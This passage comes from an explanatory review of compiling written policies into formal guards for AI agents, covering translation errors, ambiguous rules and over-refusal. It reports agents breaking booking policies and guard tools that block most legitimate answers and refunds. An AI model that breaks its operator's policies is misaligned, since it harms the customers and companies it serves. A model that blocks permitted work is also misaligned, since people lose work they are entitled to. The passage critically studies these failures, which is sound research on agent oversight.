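Each model had one attempt and received no feedback. AutoCedar generated the checks, so a few of the failures may be reasonable readings of the rules that the checks didn't allow for. Even so, these models now rarely make syntax errors, and the validator can't find most of their remaining mistakes. Zhou and colleagues also trained a much smaller model on verified examples, which raised its score to 46.9%, higher than either frontier model's.

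### Getting a person to approve the meaning

AutoCedar aims to obtain the correct formula without asking anyone to write it. Before writing a policy, it builds *floors*, which contain requests that the policy must allow, and *ceilings*, which limit what the policy may allow. These are the same as the boundary policies in the Zelkova section. A language model translates each requirement into a short condition, and a reviewer compares it with the original sentence before approving it. AutoCedar then assembles the floors and ceilings from the approved conditions.

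AutoCedar's policy was equivalent to an independently prepared one in 89.0% of 200 test cases, compared with 66.0% when the same model wrote the policy directly. The reviewer can be a person or another language model.

The reviewer also has to check the schema's vocabulary. In an example from Vatsa and colleagues, a musician wants band members to be able to download her new album. If the schema gives each user a role, the condition becomes "the user's role is band member", and members of every other band on the site can download the album too. The condition should be that the user belongs to the band that made the album. Every later check uses the same schema, so none of them can reveal the mistake.

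Automatically generated tests have a similar weakness. *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues, 2025) describes an IBM system that turns a policy into ordinary code, with a guard function that runs before each tool. One language model links the policy's sentences to the tools and invents examples of requests that obey or break each rule. The system turns these examples into tests, and a model rewrites the code until the code passes them or the model runs out of attempts.

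Zwerdling and colleagues also wrote 61 tests by hand. The best guards passed 82% of them on average when people had linked the sentences to the tools, and 75% when a model had. The guards raised the agent's success rate from 45.0% to 68.5% on 22 airline tasks in which the customer asks for something the policy forbids. But if the model interprets the basic economy rule as covering cabin upgrades, it will probably write a test that requires the guard to block them.

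A missing rule is often easier to detect than a misread one. FORGE's developers, for example, check whether their translated rules cover the original clauses. In the retail experiment with NOMOS, 21 of the 40 remaining violations were of two clauses that the compiler had never turned into rules.

### Sentences with two readings

Sometimes the problem is unclear text rather than a translator's mistake. An and colleagues found a sentence in Ryanair's refund policy under which passengers may get a refund if their departure is delayed by at least five hours. It is unclear whether this includes passengers who waited and took the flight, because other parts of the policy state when a passenger must not have travelled, but this one doesn't.

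The solver also found a conflict between two rules in the same policy. One sentence denies a refund to anyone who didn't travel on a flight that operated. A later section grants refunds to passengers whom the airline refused to let board. For such a passenger the two formulas contradict each other, so the tool returned "Impossible" and listed both rules. A person then had to decide that the second was an exception to the first.

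An ambiguity in a written rule can greatly change the measured violation rate. The airline policy in τ²-bench requires the customer's explicit confirmation before the agent changes a booking. Yu and colleagues required a new "yes" for every change, and on that reading 66.3% of the unguarded agent's write calls broke the policy. If one "yes" can cover several changes the agent announced together, the figure is 36.8%.

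Researchers who work on translation have the same difficulty with their test data. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) presents a system that turns English sentences into temporal logic. Its developers removed 48.43% of the data in existing benchmarks after finding ambiguities and inconsistencies.

### High scores for refusing too much

Amazon's tool has a "soundness" of 99.4%, by which An and colleagues mean the share of all decisions that are not wrong approvals. A tool that approved nothing would score 100% on this measure. Elsewhere in this field, a check is called sound only if it never reports that a property holds when it doesn't.

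The researchers tested 563 question-and-answer pairs three times each. To reduce translation errors, three language models translated each answer into logic, and the tool approved an answer only if the translations agreed. Across all three runs, it approved 10 of the 558 wrong answers and 169 of the 1,131 correct ones. It therefore failed to approve 85% of the correct answers, and about one in 18 of its approvals was wrong.

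No one had reviewed those policies. When people spent several hours correcting the Ryanair translation, the tool approved 45.5% of correct answers on a small test, up from 25.0%, and no wrong ones. That approval rate may be acceptable for a chatbot, which can revise an answer or pass the question to a person. But the shop would soon stop using a gateway that blocked more than half of its legitimate refunds.

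Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, used a medical policy with 88 rules to test agents that work with patients' records, and coded 23 of the rules by hand. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, then had a language model translate the policy into Cedar. Cedar's tools checked each draft for errors, while other models judged whether the draft matched the policy's text.

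Mondl and colleagues replayed recorded runs through the Cedar policy. On ordinary tasks with no attacker, it blocked 167 of 300 runs that had already passed the handwritten checks. They take this as evidence that their translation covers more of the written policy, and it probably does. But most of the runs Cedar allowed only read data. Of the 86 runs that tried to write to a patient's record, it blocked 85. A policy that refused every write would have blocked all 86. To show that Cedar blocked the right calls, someone would have to review them and decide which ones a hospital would want to stop.

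Many of the refusals came from two rules that require the agent to restate the patient's identity and get the user's confirmation before writing. A live agent could respond to such a refusal by asking for confirmation, which a recorded agent can't do, so the policy would probably prevent less work in live use than it did in the replay.

Two of the rules also conflict. One forbids the agent to mark an order "stat" (urgent) unless the user asked for urgency. The other, copied from the code of the earlier study, rejects any priority except "stat". If the user hasn't asked for urgency, the agent can't give an order any priority. A solver could find this conflict, but a general search for policies that deny everything would miss it, because orders with no stated priority still pass.

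### Rules that resist translation

Hong and colleagues judged that software could exactly enforce 74% of the requirements in three agent benchmarks. Nearly all of those needed only simple checks, mostly on a tool's arguments. So a company can enforce most of its rules without temporal logic or a solver, if they resemble those in the benchmarks.

Many of the remaining rules concern the meaning of text. Mondl and colleagues left several of these out of their Cedar policy, including rules that the agent should summarise a patient's record instead of copying it, should not fill in details that the user hasn't given, and should not claim success without checking. Cedar could compare a score from a language model with a threshold, as AgentCore's policies can, but the model would in effect be making the decision.

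For other rules, the formula is only an approximation. The medical policy requires the agent to retrieve no more data than it needs. Mondl and colleagues translated this into Cedar as a limit of 50 records per request, a number they chose themselves. The limit allows a request for 40 unnecessary records but blocks a request for 60 that a doctor needs. The rule about urgent orders depends on a search of the user's messages for words such as "rush" and "right away", so a message like "there's no rush" could count as a request for urgency.

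A rule may also depend on a fact that the formula has no way to mention. *NeuroSTAR* translated driving laws into temporal logic, and the main obstacle was the limited list of basic facts available to the formulas. The shop would have the same difficulty with a rule about damaged parcels if none of its tools recorded whether a parcel was damaged.

Finally, some rules are too vague to translate. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 benchmarks for the safety and security of agents and found that 61% stated no requirements. Another 24% gave only broad goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe", without defining the word. The shop's Rule 4 is more specific, but before anybody can write a formula for it, the shop has to decide whether a customer who asks about their own order counts as "outside the company".
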